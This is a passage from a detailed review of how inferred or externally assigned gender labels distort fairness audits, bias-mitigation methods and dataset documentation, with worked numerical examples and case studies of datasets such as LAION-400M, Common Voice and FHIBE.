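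Correction also fails when there are more groups than labels. A tool that returns only "male" and "female" lets the auditor calculate only two average pass rates, which aren't enough to work out separate rates for women, men and non-binary people. The auditor needs self-reports from non-binary people, and will probably have to ask everyone if the group is small.

### Using probabilities

Kurbucz points out that these corrections require a sample with true labels or a statistical model of the groups, and an analyst may have neither. The analyst can instead keep the gender probability that a name tool assigns to each person, without turning it into a label.

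Suppose that the hiring program has judged 3,000 people with three kinds of name. As before, women pass 40% of the time and men 50%:

| Kind of name | People | Share who are women | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women's | 1,000 | 90% | 41% |
| Shared, like Robin | 1,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Mostly men's | 1,000 | 10% | 49% |

With only the table to work from, an auditor who uses hard labels drops the people named Robin and compares 41% with 49%, a gap of eight points. Counting each person fractionally, as Chen and colleagues did with race, gives a gap of 4.3 points.

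The third method fits a line to the points. From the bottom row to the top, the share of women rises by 80 percentage points and the pass rate falls by 8. An all-women group would therefore pass 10 points less often than an all-men group, which is the true gap. The Robins stay in the analysis and fall on the line. Kurbucz works with this kind of regression and shows how to calculate, from the probabilities and control variables alone, how much hard labels would distort each comparison. An auditor can therefore check in advance whether hard labels are safe to use.

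The line gives the right answer on two conditions. The first is that the probabilities are correct for this pool of people. Small errors matter more when the names are ambiguous. If the true gap is 10 points and a tool reports 90% and 10% where the true shares are 95% and 5%, the line gives a gap of 11.3 points. If the tool makes the same five-point error with ambiguous names, reporting 60% and 40% where the true shares are 65% and 35%, the line gives 15 points. Most Chinese names written in Latin letters are ambiguous in this way.

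The second condition is that a name affects the outcome only through the person's gender, after adjusting for things like age. This is hard to believe in hiring. Suppose the mostly-women's names in the table are old-fashioned and the program marks older applicants down, so this group passes 37% of the time instead of 41%. The line now gives a gap of 15 points, and a third of that gap comes from age. Adjusting for age fixes this if the auditor knows everybody's age. But adjusting for too much removes the information needed to estimate the gap. If a tool guesses gender from occupation alone and the auditor also adjusts for occupation, the adjustment removes all variation in the probabilities, and no line can be fitted.

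### Putting bounds on the gap

An auditor who doubts these conditions can still calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the data. The simplest case is when most people have reported their gender and a few have not.

In the first example in New York's published rule, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, a ratio of 0.98, and the auditor leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women and the software rejected every one of them, the women's rate would drop from 47% to 39% and the ratio to 0.81. No other combination of sexes and outcomes brings the ratio below 0.80, so the software passes the four-fifths test whoever the missing people are.

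In the city's second example, a program scores applicants, and a person counts as successful if they score above the median. The success rates are 54.3% for 92 men and 44.7% for 76 women, a ratio of 0.82, and the gender of another 15 people is unknown. The ratio falls below 0.8, to 0.79, if just three of those 15 are women with low scores, and to 0.69 if all of them are. People of unknown gender make up about 8% of this example and 9% of the first, so an auditor can't tell from their share alone whether the missing labels matter.

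Auditors often have no self-reported gender to work with. They have one file with names and outcomes and another, such as birth registrations, with names and genders, but no file with all three. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, studies this case. According to Kurbucz's summary of their result, an auditor cannot tell from such data which members of a name group had the good outcomes, and so can usually estimate the gap between genders only as a range.

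The three kinds of name show how this works. Of the 1,000 people with mostly women's names, 900 are women, 100 are men, and 410 passed. At most 100 of those who passed can be men, so between 310 and 410 women passed:

| Kind of name | Women | Men | Passed | Fewest women who passed | Most women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women's | 900 | 100 | 410 | 310 | 410 |
| Shared | 500 | 500 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
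| Mostly men's | 100 | 900 | 490 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 310 | 960 |

The women's pass rate is therefore between 21% and 64%. If it is 21%, the men's rate is 48.7 points higher, and if it is 64%, the men's rate is 38 points lower, so the data alone don't establish which group does better.

Bounds become useful when names predict gender more accurately. If 10,000 people have names held by women 99% of the time and another 10,000 have names held by men 99% of the time, the same calculation puts the gap between 7.8 and 11.8 points. An auditor can also state an added assumption. For example, if women do no better than men within any kind of name, the smallest possible gap in the table is 4.3 points, the same figure fractional counting gave.

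Unlike the simple correction, these bounds hold even if people with misleading names do unusually well or badly. But they depend on correct shares of women, so both files must describe the same population. For example, birth registrations from the United States would give the wrong share for applicants named Andrea in Italy.

If the range is very wide, the auditor may need to give up on the gender gap and report something the data can support. Bogen describes comparing surrogate characteristics, such as postcodes, without drawing conclusions about individuals, and searching for groups with bad results without first naming a demographic category. In the example, the auditor could report that people whose names are mostly women's names pass eight points less often than people whose names are mostly men's names, which is true whatever anyone's gender is.

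### What an audit with incomplete labels should report

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine items that an audit should disclose, based on a large experiment on US census survey data. Each simulated audit compared an ordinary prediction model with four methods of reducing its bias and recommended one of the five.

Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Hiding all the labels changed it in 60.2%, but some of these changes were between methods that gave identical predictions. Two of the methods need group labels to have any effect, and without them they produce the same predictions as the ordinary model. Counting identical models once lowers the figure to 43.7%.

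The experiment hid labels only from the methods for reducing bias and used the complete set to measure the results, which a real auditor with missing labels can't do. It therefore doesn't show that missing labels do little harm to an audit. The rerun also drew different people from the survey, so the 53.8% reflects the change in sample as well as the random steps inside the software.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
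|---|---|
| Every method the audit could have recommended | Treating a change in the list of methods as a real effect |
| The rule for choosing, including how it breaks ties | Reading a recommendation without its rule |
| Which methods gave identical predictions | Counting a new name as a new result |
| How often a rerun with all labels changes the result | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
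| How many people have labels and how many are unknown | Taking the coverage on trust |
| Whether labels are missing at random, and for whom | Assuming that all groups lose labels equally |
| Gaps for combinations of race and sex | Missing a harm to, say, Black women |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everybody for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes | Treating an unstable ranking as fixed |

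The eighth item comes from a result for a method that set a separate cut-off for each group to equalize error rates. The method narrowed the gap between combined race and sex groups by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served group. Publishing only the gap would have made this look like progress.

New York's rule already requires much of the fifth, seventh and eighth items on the list. But none of the nine items covers who supplied the labels or how often they are wrong, so an audit could disclose all nine while using a name tool that mislabels 43% of Chinese women. An auditor who uses external labels should also report the tool and its cut-off, the precisions from the validation sample, and that sample's response rate. The report should include both the measured gap and the corrected one, along with the assumption that connects them.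 These disclosures are separate from the documentation that should accompany a dataset, since the same dataset can be used in many audits.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, come close to this standard but have no correction to offer. They studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews even for rejected papers. Among 10,416 borderline submissions from 2019 to 2025, they tested whether area chairs, who make the final decisions, favored all-male teams over teams with the same reviewer scores and at least one woman. They inferred the authors' genders from their names.

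In one half of the data, teams with a member inferred to be a woman were 2.6 points more likely to be accepted, and in the other half they were 0.6 points less likely. Ibrahim and colleagues drew no conclusion about gender bias, and wrote that "every gender statement is conditional on that instrument". They registered a plan to check the labels against true ones and correct for the errors, but have not yet carried it out, and they want readers to treat the gender results as exploratory until then. They released no labels for individuals and suppressed results for any group of fewer than ten papers.

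Their caution is justified, because coding whole teams multiplies the errors. A team counts as mixed if the tool labels even one author a woman. If mistakes on different authors are independent, Lockhart and colleagues' error rates imply that a tool that mislabels 2% of men would wrongly count about 10% of five-man teams as mixed. At the 13% rate for Chinese men, it would wrongly count half of them. A comparison between "all-male" and "mixed" teams would then partly reflect how often the tool mislabels different kinds of names.

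The label does suit the question of whether area chairs respond to the gender that authors' names suggest. Reviewing at ICLR is double-blind, but an area chair may have seen the paper online beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues found that teams with an inferred woman had almost the same small advantage whether a preprint had revealed the authors (0.5 points) or not (0.6 points), which gives no sign that chairs were responding to the gender the names suggested. The uncorrected labels are a poor guide to whether women's papers fare worse than men's for some other reason, because that question is about the authors themselves.

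## How gender labels shape the models trained on them

Wrong gender labels distort an audit's report about a system, but in training they can change the system itself. The damage depends on how the label is used. A model may learn to predict it, as face classifiers do. A fairness method may use it to determine whose results to even out. Developers also use labels to describe a training dataset and choose which data to keep.

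### Learning the annotators' habits

Suppose annotators label 1,000 photographs by hair length alone, writing "woman" for long hair and "man" for short hair. A company then trains a face classifier on their labels:

| | People | Annotators' label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with long hair | 400 | Woman | Woman |
| Women with short hair | 100 | Man | Man |
| Men with short hair | 450 | Man | Man |
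| Men with long hair | 50 | Woman | Woman |

The rule "long hair means woman" fits every label, so the classifier doesn't need to learn anything else. It scores 100% against new labels from the same annotators but 85% against people's own answers, misclassifying 20% of the women and 10% of the men. Training on a million more photographs labeled this way would only reinforce the rule.

Random errors do less damage than the hair habit. If annotators knew everyone's gender but clicked the wrong button on 10% of the photographs, most labels for any kind of face would still be right, and a classifier with enough examples could learn to ignore the errors. Unlike the hair habit, which makes a classifier look better than it is, random errors would make this one look worse, because even if it got everyone right, it would score only 90% on labels with the same rate of errors.

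Real classifiers may well use hair too, though Quaresmini and Zanotti cite work that traced the decision to regions of the face. They argue that software relying on hair, make-up or clothes may absorb stereotypes and work poorly on new groups of people. They also argue that better categories would not help everyone, because some people reject being categorized at all. They did not test either claim experimentally.

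To check whether a model has learned its annotators' mistakes, researchers need people's own answers as well as the annotators'. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses self-reported emotions from 1.7 million posts on TalkLife, a social media site where users tag each post with their mood and can state their gender. Every program the study tested, from word lists to language models, confused positive and negative posts more often when the writer was a man.

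Human annotators made a similar mistake in a separate set of 1,001 short texts, choosing the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for texts by men and 23.6% for texts by women. Smirnov and colleagues suspect that models learn this from annotators, but did not train the same model on both kinds of label. Men may also put less emotion into their writing, in which case any reader would miss more of it.

At the annotators' error rates, a reader would detect the emotion in 76.4% of women's texts and 72.2% of men's, so a group of women would appear 5.8% sadder than an equally sad group of men. The false difference would exceed 10% for nearly half of the combinations of model and mood that Smirnov and colleagues examined.

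### Fairness methods that help the labeled group

A fairness method adjusts a model so that a rate, such as the pass rate, is similar across groups. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, most research on these methods assumes everyone's group is known.

Suppose a hiring program passes 40% of women and 50% of men, and 10% of the gender labels are wrong at random. The company lowers the bar for everyone labeled a woman until the two labeled groups pass at the same rate:

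| | People | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labeled women | 900 | 40% | 48% |
| Women labeled men | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Men labeled men | 900 | 50% | 50% |
| Men labeled women | 100 | 50% | 58% |

Both labeled groups now pass 49% of the time, but the actual pass rates are 47.2% for women and 50.8% for men. This gap of 3.6 points remains because 100 women were mislabeled as men and got no help, while 100 men mislabeled as women got help meant for women.

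The label errors were unrelated to outcomes until the company lowered the passing threshold for people labeled as women. After that, women with the wrong label were less likely to pass than other women. An auditor using the same labels would report no gender gap, so the company needs some self-reported gender data to see this effect.

Random label errors are easier to handle if the method changes the model without treating people differently according to their label. With two groups, no gap between the labeled groups then means no gap between the real groups, as long as the errors stay unrelated to the model's decisions. If the method allows a small gap, Lamy and colleagues propose lowering the limit. For example, if the labels shrink gaps to 84% of their size and the company wants a real gap of at most 5 points, it would need to allow only 4.2 points between the labeled groups.

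### From random flips to real gender classifiers

An early general result on this problem came from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. They considered a model that meets a fairness target for the labeled groups, and proved a limit on how far it can miss the target for a real group:

largest possible miss for a group ≤ share of that group with the wrong label

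In the hiring example, 10% of women have the wrong label, so their pass rate can fall at most 10 points below the overall rate of 49%. It fell 1.8 points below. This simple limit holds only if the labeling errors don't change the group's size. It would not apply to the Chinese scholars whom genderize.io labeled, because the tool mislabeled far more of the women than of the men.

Wang and colleagues then changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random in two datasets. The groups were based on race in one and education in the other, not on gender. As the share of changed labels rose, the ordinary method still met its target for the labeled groups but missed it by more for the real ones. They proposed two fixes. One makes the model meet the target for every grouping consistent with the known error rate. The other uses a small sample with both real and altered labels to estimate how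 likely each person is to belong to each group. Both met the target on average at every level of label error, but their predictions were less accurate.

The two 2020 repairs did less well in a wider comparison, *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023). Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson trained 14 classifiers on four datasets, flipped between 10% and 90% of the sex labels, and measured fairness with the original labels. Both repairs had accuracy problems, and one also gave unstable fairness results. Two ordinary fairness methods performed well, as did a method that doesn't use sex labels and gives extra weight to the kinds of people the model gets wrong.

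This result is encouraging for companies with poor labels, but the test may have been too easy. When half of the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information about gender, so a method that still gives fair results can't be getting its fairness from them. On two of the four datasets, models with no fairness method were already roughly fair to both sexes. The fairness measure also averages two differences that can cancel. If a model wrongly accepts women 10 percentage points more often than men and rightly accepts them 10 points less often, it scores zero, which counts as perfectly fair. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that a company needs good demographic data to check a method that trains without it.

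Labels from real gender classifiers gave a clearer result. Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, used software to guess the political party of 736 politicians from their Twitter posts. They ran six fairness methods with the politicians' recorded gender, then with labels from three gender classifiers. These classifiers were right about 83% to 88% of the men but only 57% to 68% of the women. The fairness score is one gender's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's, the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses:

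| Method | What it changes | Score with inferred gender | Score with recorded gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Resampling | Which examples the model trains on | 0.68–0.70 | 0.90 |
| Reweighting | How much each example counts | 0.70–0.72 | 0.91 |
| Disparate impact remover | The input data, to make the groups look alike | 0.67–0.68 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial debiasing | The model, so that its output doesn't reveal gender | 0.67–0.68 | 0.86 |
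| Exponentiated gradient | The model, through a fairness target in training | 0.72–0.73 | 0.89 |
| Threshold optimizer | The cut-off for each group | 0.70–0.71 | 0.94 |

All six methods passed the 0.8 threshold with recorded gender, and none did with inferred gender. The best result with inferred labels was only about half the improvement achieved with recorded gender. Wang and Singh emphasize that every method still did better than no intervention, and they recommend using inferred labels if they are at least 75% accurate. That recommendation is based partly on a test set of only about 150 politicians.

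They also simulated label errors at chosen rates in two larger datasets. Two of the methods, which use the labels in both training and prediction, did as well with every label wrong as with every label right, because swapping everyone's label leaves the same people grouped together. Results also changed little when one group had more errors than the other. But the simulation picked the mislabeled people at random within each group, so it did not test errors related to outcomes, which do the most harm in an audit.

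Using inferred labels in a fairness method can also leave a group worse off than using no fairness method at all. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) used labels from five demographic inference tools in a method for ranking people fairly. In a dataset about equestrians, labeling errors caused the method to disadvantage Hispanic men, who were not disadvantaged in the ordinary ranking.

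Newer methods still have to estimate how many labels are wrong. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) trains detectors of fake faces and estimates that 2% of the demographic labels are wrong. For the generated faces, an error can only mean a label that doesn't match how the face looks. In tests on tabular data with deliberately added label errors, older methods left larger gaps between groups as the error rate rose, and the new method kept those gaps smaller.

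### Labeling the people in 400 million pictures

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web that developers use to train models that connect images with text. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, researchers labeled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in it. That is too many for human annotators, so they trained a classifier on other models' answers:

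1. They cut 3 million people out of the pictures and asked three vision-language models whether each cut-out showed only male people, only female people, both, or no clear gender.
2. They took 25,000 examples of each answer, generally using only those on which all three models agreed. Unanimous examples of "both" were so rare that they replaced one of the models and accepted two votes out of three for about a quarter of that group.
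3. They trained a smaller classifier on 80,000 of these examples and ran it on every person at least 30 pixels wide and high. Below that size, software no longer agreed reliably with human annotators.

The original three models agreed on about 73% of the 3 million cut-outs. The other 27% presumably included many of the hard cases, and few of them reached the training or test data. The classifier's 97% accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduces those models' labels on easier pictures. It scored 95% and 90% against human labels in two other datasets. The researchers attribute the lower score partly to annotators' mistakes, because several models disagreed with the annotators on 10% to 13% of the people. Errors shared by the models would also cause this disagreement, although the researchers checked some of the disputed pictures and thought the models were right about a few.

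Two people also checked 648 of the new labels and found no case in which the classifier had confused male and female. But, as in the hair-length problem, the classifier sometimes relied on appearance. When a person was mostly hidden, it sometimes chose a gender based on their clothes, while the human annotators chose "unclear".

The researchers did not include a non-binary label. They argue that a picture can't show whether someone is non-binary, and that existing models almost never assign the label anyway. They acknowledge that leaving it out adds to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets.

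### From skewed captions to skewed models

The researchers then used the labels to test whether models pick up gender bias from their training data. For each of about 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they found the pictures with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. Next they measured how strongly versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women or men. They also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw 100 people for each word and counted the women.

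Words that appeared with more pictures of women in the data were usually more associated with women in the models. A linear fit from the data to the models explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words for CLIP, depending on the test images, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarize this by saying that the data explains 60% to 70% of gender bias in the models.

That figure is a correlation, so it does not show that removing the skew from the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a larger collection, which the researchers expect to resemble LAION-400M, and other web data probably has similar skews. The labels may also have strengthened the correlation, because one of the three models that supplied training labels for the dataset classifier also labeled the people in Stable Diffusion's images. A tendency such as judging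 gender by clothes could therefore affect both sets of labels. This overlap cannot explain the whole result, because CLIP still showed a strong correlation when the researchers tested it with pictures from other sources.

Suppose that 30% of the "surgeon" pictures and 90% of the "ballet dancer" pictures show women. If the classifier labels a fifth of the women in surgical scrubs as men and makes no other mistakes, it will label 24% of the surgeons and 90% of the dancers as women. The measured gap between the two jobs is then 66 points instead of 60, so the dataset appears more stereotyped than it is.

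Changing the training data gives stronger evidence of cause. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, then trained language models of two sizes on the changed text. Both models became less biased, with a smaller gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that went against it. This shows that the pairing of gender and profession in the data affects the model. Because the pronouns were already in the text, the experiment did not involve guessing anyone's gender from appearance, so it did not test the effect of wrong guesses.

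Wrong guesses about gender could distort a dataset that a developer tries to balance. For example, a hypothetical collection might have 10,000 pictures of doctors, 3,000 of them women. Of those women, 600 have short hair and are wrongly labeled "man". The developer therefore counts 2,400 women and 7,600 men, keeps all the pictures labeled "woman", and picks 2,400 of those labeled "man" at random. Only about 190 of the 600 short-haired women remain, so their share of the women doctors falls from 20% to about 7%. The balanced set would give an image generator a higher proportion of women doctors to train on, but almost all of them would have long hair.

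### Training on people's own answers

Self-reports avoid the annotators' habits, but developers can still lose or blur them before training. Small groups are often left out. TalkLife lets users choose "non-binary" or write in their own term, but Smirnov and colleagues analyzed only women and men because the other groups had too little data. The experiment in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* reported no results for groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. If 0.5% of people are non-binary, a test set would need about 5,000 people for them to reach that cutoff.

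A small group also has little influence on a model when it is kept in the training data. Suppose a training set has 980 women and men and 20 non-binary people. Cutting the error rate for non-binary people from 50% to 10% would prevent eight errors, and so would cutting the rate for everyone else by about 0.8 points. Unless the developer gives the small group extra weight, the two improvements count equally in training.

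Merging small groups keeps the data but can change what the label means. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognize gendered language with the labels "masculine", "feminine" and "neutral". The "neutral" category covered both non-binary characters and things with no gender, such as a magic tree. In Wikipedia, the words most typical of gender-neutral pages included "volcanic", "glacial" and "westward". A classifier trained on those pages would learn to associate neutral text with landscapes, which would not help it recognize text about a non-binary person. Dinan and colleagues measured the word frequencies, but their new test set had only masculine and feminine examples, so they could not use it to measure how the classifier treats non-binary people.

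Some people decline to answer demographic questions, and many fairness methods cannot use incomplete records. If a dataset records gender, race and marital status, and 5% of the answers to each question are missing independently, dropping every incomplete record removes 14% of the people. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) tested a method that keeps incomplete records and uses whatever group information remains. After 1% of the marital status entries in an income dataset were deleted, this method gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than one that dropped the incomplete records.

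Researchers can also fill the gaps with predictions. In the experiments for *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023), existing fairness methods handled the prediction errors well. The paper's own method applies the fairness rule only to people whose group the software can predict with confidence. If the missing attribute were gender, the rule would probably leave out people like Robin, although the experiments did not test this. Both studies also treat missing answers as a technical problem, and deleting entries at random does not imitate people refusing to answer.

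Even if every self-report is correct, a photograph may not contain the information the classifier needs. Suppose the company in the first example replaces the annotators' labels with self-reports from all 1,000 people, but the pictures show nothing useful apart from hair. Of the 550 people with short hair, 450 are men, so the classifier's best guess for all of them is still "man", and it makes the same 150 mistakes as before. The only improvement is that the company's own test now measures its accuracy as 85% instead of 100%.

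If 20 of the 1,000 people had answered "non-binary", they would be a minority among both the long-haired and the short-haired people. A classifier that chooses the most likely label would never choose "non-binary", even though all 20 labels were correct. The same happens with voices if pitch is the only information in the recording. Adding a "non-binary" option to the training data is therefore not enough for the classifier to recognize non-binary people. If it did return that label, it would be relying on some visible style that the non-binary people in the training data happened to share.

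## What datasets disclose about their gender labels

People who reuse a dataset usually can't ask its subjects their gender or question the annotators. They have to rely on what the dataset's makers wrote about the labels, and the makers often wrote nothing.

### Face databases

Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed 92 face databases drawn from the image databases mentioned in 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. They read each database's papers, websites and slides to see whether its makers had recorded race or gender and explained how.

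| What the makers provide | Databases |
|---|---|
| A gender label on every image | 33 |
| Only a summary of race or gender, such as "56% female" | 25 |
| Neither | 34 |

Only four of the 33 database makers explained how they had labeled gender. PubFig used labels on which crowd workers agreed unanimously, and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark used names and titles. FAMILY101 had crowd workers find pictures of celebrity families, whose members carry labels such as "son" and "wife". IBM's Diversity in Faces used both software and crowd workers, and users can see both results for every image. None of the four relied on asking the people in the pictures.

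Any explanation was enough to pass the test. The count also depends on whether to include the film-actor database whose makers took gender from IMDb. Scheuerman and colleagues don't seem to have counted it, and including it would raise the total from four to five.

Fifteen of the 33 databases also had a race label on every image. Their makers explained where the race labels came from in six of the 15 (40%), but explained gender labels 12% of the time, perhaps because they thought gender needed no explanation.

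The summaries were even less informative. For 24 of the 25 databases that had only a summary, the makers gave no source for the gender categories. The reviewers generally assumed that the makers had either asked the subjects or assigned the categories themselves. A figure such as "56% female" could therefore be based on self-identified or externally assigned labels.

The review covers databases that researchers were citing before 2020, and some of them date from the 1990s. It says little about newer collections.

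### Speech research

Papers about gender are often vague about it too. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, searched ten years of papers from Interspeech, a speech research conference, for the words "gender" and "sex". They dropped papers that only used gender to balance a sample and read the remaining 107:

| Question | Yes | No | Partly or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define gender or sex? | 12 | 79 | 16 |
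| Does its definition go beyond two categories? | 9 | 92 | 6 |
| Does it mention perceived gender? | 16 | 88 | 3 |
| Does it distinguish sex from gender? | 14 | 86 | 7 |

All of the papers analyzed sex or gender, but 73.8% gave no definition, and 82% neither used nor defined the term "perceived gender". The second figure is a weaker criticism, because a paper that only uses speakers' own answers may not need the term.

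Results can be hard to interpret when a paper doesn't define its gender terms. One paper claimed that vocal tract length depends on "the speaker's gender", though that length is a bodily trait. Another described its speakers as "34 male, 35 female, 17 transgender", so readers can't tell how many were women. Sanchez and colleagues found more definitions in 2023 than in earlier years, but most papers that year still had none.

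Several authors treated gender as binary because their datasets did. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited eight English speech datasets. They chose six that developers are likely to use to compare how well software serves different groups, and two designed to include queer speakers. They use "queer" for all LGBTQIA+ people, but they could measure only gender identity because speech datasets rarely record other aspects of queer identity.

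In all eight datasets, the speakers supplied their own gender labels. That is much better than the face databases, but the options differed:

| Dataset | Speakers | Options | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | Five categories, including transgender man, transgender woman and non-binary | 1.44% |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Four categories | 0% |
| Edinburgh accents corpus | 122 | Free text | 0.82% |
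| English Dialects | 120 | Male, female | 0% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Male, female | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male, female | 0% |
| Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech | 14 | Free text | 100% |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Free text | 45% |

The 0.82% represents one person, and the 1.44% represents about 80 people under three different labels. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that the six general datasets have too few queer speakers for a reliable comparison.

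The zeros for the datasets with two gender options reflect what the makers recorded, which may differ from who took part. A transgender man who ticked "male" would be in the dataset, but his label would not show that he is transgender. Common Voice offered more options, so its zero needs a different explanation.

### Checking the audit against the releases

Anyone with a microphone can contribute to Mozilla's Common Voice dataset by reading sentences aloud, and contributors can choose to give their gender. Sheppard and colleagues report that none of the speakers openly identified as transgender or non-binary. They describe the dataset's labels as binary in one passage and list four categories in another.

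Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the datasheet for an English release three versions later, has these figures:

| Gender | Speakers | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Male, masculine | 18,513 | 1,114,005 |
| Female, feminine | 5,531 | 457,042 |
| Transgender | 11 | 156 |
| Non-binary | 17 | 401 |
| Prefer not to say | 42 | 1,989 |
| Unspecified | 77,894 | 1,000,666 |
| Total in the dataset | 99,724 | 2,574,404 |

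The 28 transgender and non-binary speakers in Common Voice 25.0 may all have joined, or filled in the gender field, after version 22.0. The auditors may instead have relied on a rounded summary. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* gives each gender's share of the clips in whole percentages and lists only male, female and undefined. Those speakers' 557 clips in version 25.0 are about 0.02% of the total, which would round to zero.

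The auditors' main point holds either way, because 28 people out of almost 100,000 is very few. But 78% of the speakers left their gender blank. If one in 200 of them is transgender, roughly the census estimate for England and Wales, that group includes about 390 transgender speakers. The dataset may therefore contain many more transgender voices than its labels show, but auditors can't use the unlabeled ones.

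The rows for speakers add up to 102,008, which is 2,284 more speakers than the dataset contains. Some people probably appear in two rows, for example because they recorded clips both before and after filling in their gender. The rows for clips add up to 145 fewer than the total. Mozilla included "Intersex" when it announced the current options, but the datasheet has no row for it, so the missing clips may belong there.

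The announcement also lists the original options, which were "Female", "Other" and "Male". In the English release statistics from Common Voice (2022), about 2% of the clips, or roughly 43,000, were labeled "other". The datasheet for version 25.0 has no "other" row, and its transgender and non-binary rows together hold 557 clips. The old answers may now be counted as unspecified, but the datasheet does not show whether this happened. A study cited by Sheppard and colleagues found that speech software did much worse for speakers labeled "other" in version 16.0. A researcher repeating the comparison on version 25.0 would not find that group in the datasheet.

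The column name can also mislead, because Common Voice contributors fill in a field called "Sex or Gender" but the released files store the answer under "gender". Mozilla's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice* describes the options as overlapping, while Sheppard and colleagues describe them as mutually exclusive. If speakers can choose only one, an analyst who counts women will miss the transgender women who picked "Transgender".

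The audit's account of Fairspeech, a Meta dataset, is less clear. Sheppard and colleagues, who all list Meta as an affiliation, write that Fairspeech has strictly binary categories. Elsewhere they write that it let people identify as something else, and they quote researchers who had left out non-binary speakers because there were too few. But they cite a paper on another Meta dataset, Casual Conversations, for the quotation. The titles of the Fairspeech and Casual Conversations papers begin with the same six words, so the auditors may have confused the two.

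The zero for Fairspeech could mean that the form had no other option, that it did but nobody chose one, or that the makers removed the people who did. In the last case, Meta may still have the recordings and could release them. The audit doesn't show which of these happened, so readers would need to check Fairspeech's own documentation before repeating any of them.

Sanchez and colleagues write that the 2021 release of Common Voice let contributors choose only "female" or "male", although Mozilla lists "Other" among the original options.

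### When the documentation exists but nobody reads it

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents 226 datasets used in 558 articles on fairness. It attributes poor understanding of the data to information that either was never written down or doesn't reach the people who need it.

German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, has the second problem. It was the third most popular dataset in their survey, with 35 uses. Many researchers have used it to compare women and men, and such comparisons continued to be published after a 2019 paper by Ulrike Grömping showed that the applicants' sex can't be reliably recovered from the data.

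Fabris and colleagues also sorted datasets by the source of their demographic labels, such as self-reports, crowd workers or software. They listed the US mortgage data under self-reports, although lenders judge the sex of some applicants who decline to answer. Listing one source for the whole dataset is therefore too coarse, and readers can learn more from the flags that mark which entries the lenders made.

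They found no dataset in which people had described their own demographics in free text. The Edinburgh accents corpus, a speech dataset that appeared a year later, includes such descriptions.

Combining datasets can also exclude people. Climate Assembly UK recorded gender in more than two categories. When researchers used it with a second dataset that had only two, a common solution was to remove everyone who was neither female nor male. The original documentation, though correct, no longer described the data in the analysis.

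### Sony's FHIBE

A datasheet is a document that dataset makers publish to explain how they built and labeled the data. Timnit Gebru and co-authors proposed a standard version with over fifty questions in 2018. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) answer such questions about Sony's photographs and describe the pronoun labels in unusual detail.

Hutiri and Hoag list the source of every label: the camera, the people in the picture, the annotators or the dataset's makers. Each person in a picture reported their own pronouns and could choose "Prefer not to say". Hutiri and Hoag write that these answers are "taken at face value as there is no way to validate them".

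The datasheet also shows which self-reported entries Sony's checkers could replace. They examined many of the entries only for systematic errors, but they could supply their own entry for apparent skin tone, hair color, hairstyle or facial marks if they thought the original was wrong. Pronouns are not on that list, so a checker could correct the color of a woman's hair but could not change "she" to "he" on the grounds that her hair was short.

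Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that some answers may be inaccurate because information about a person's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some countries. Sony therefore let people choose categories that were acceptable in their circumstances. This protects the participants, but a non-binary person in a hostile country may have deliberately chosen "he" or "she".

A close reading still leaves some questions:

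- **What Sony collected.** One passage includes gender identity and biological sex among the things people reported about themselves. The detailed list of sources has only pronouns, and so does the list of sensitive data. Sony may have collected the other two and withheld them, or the passage may be a mistake.
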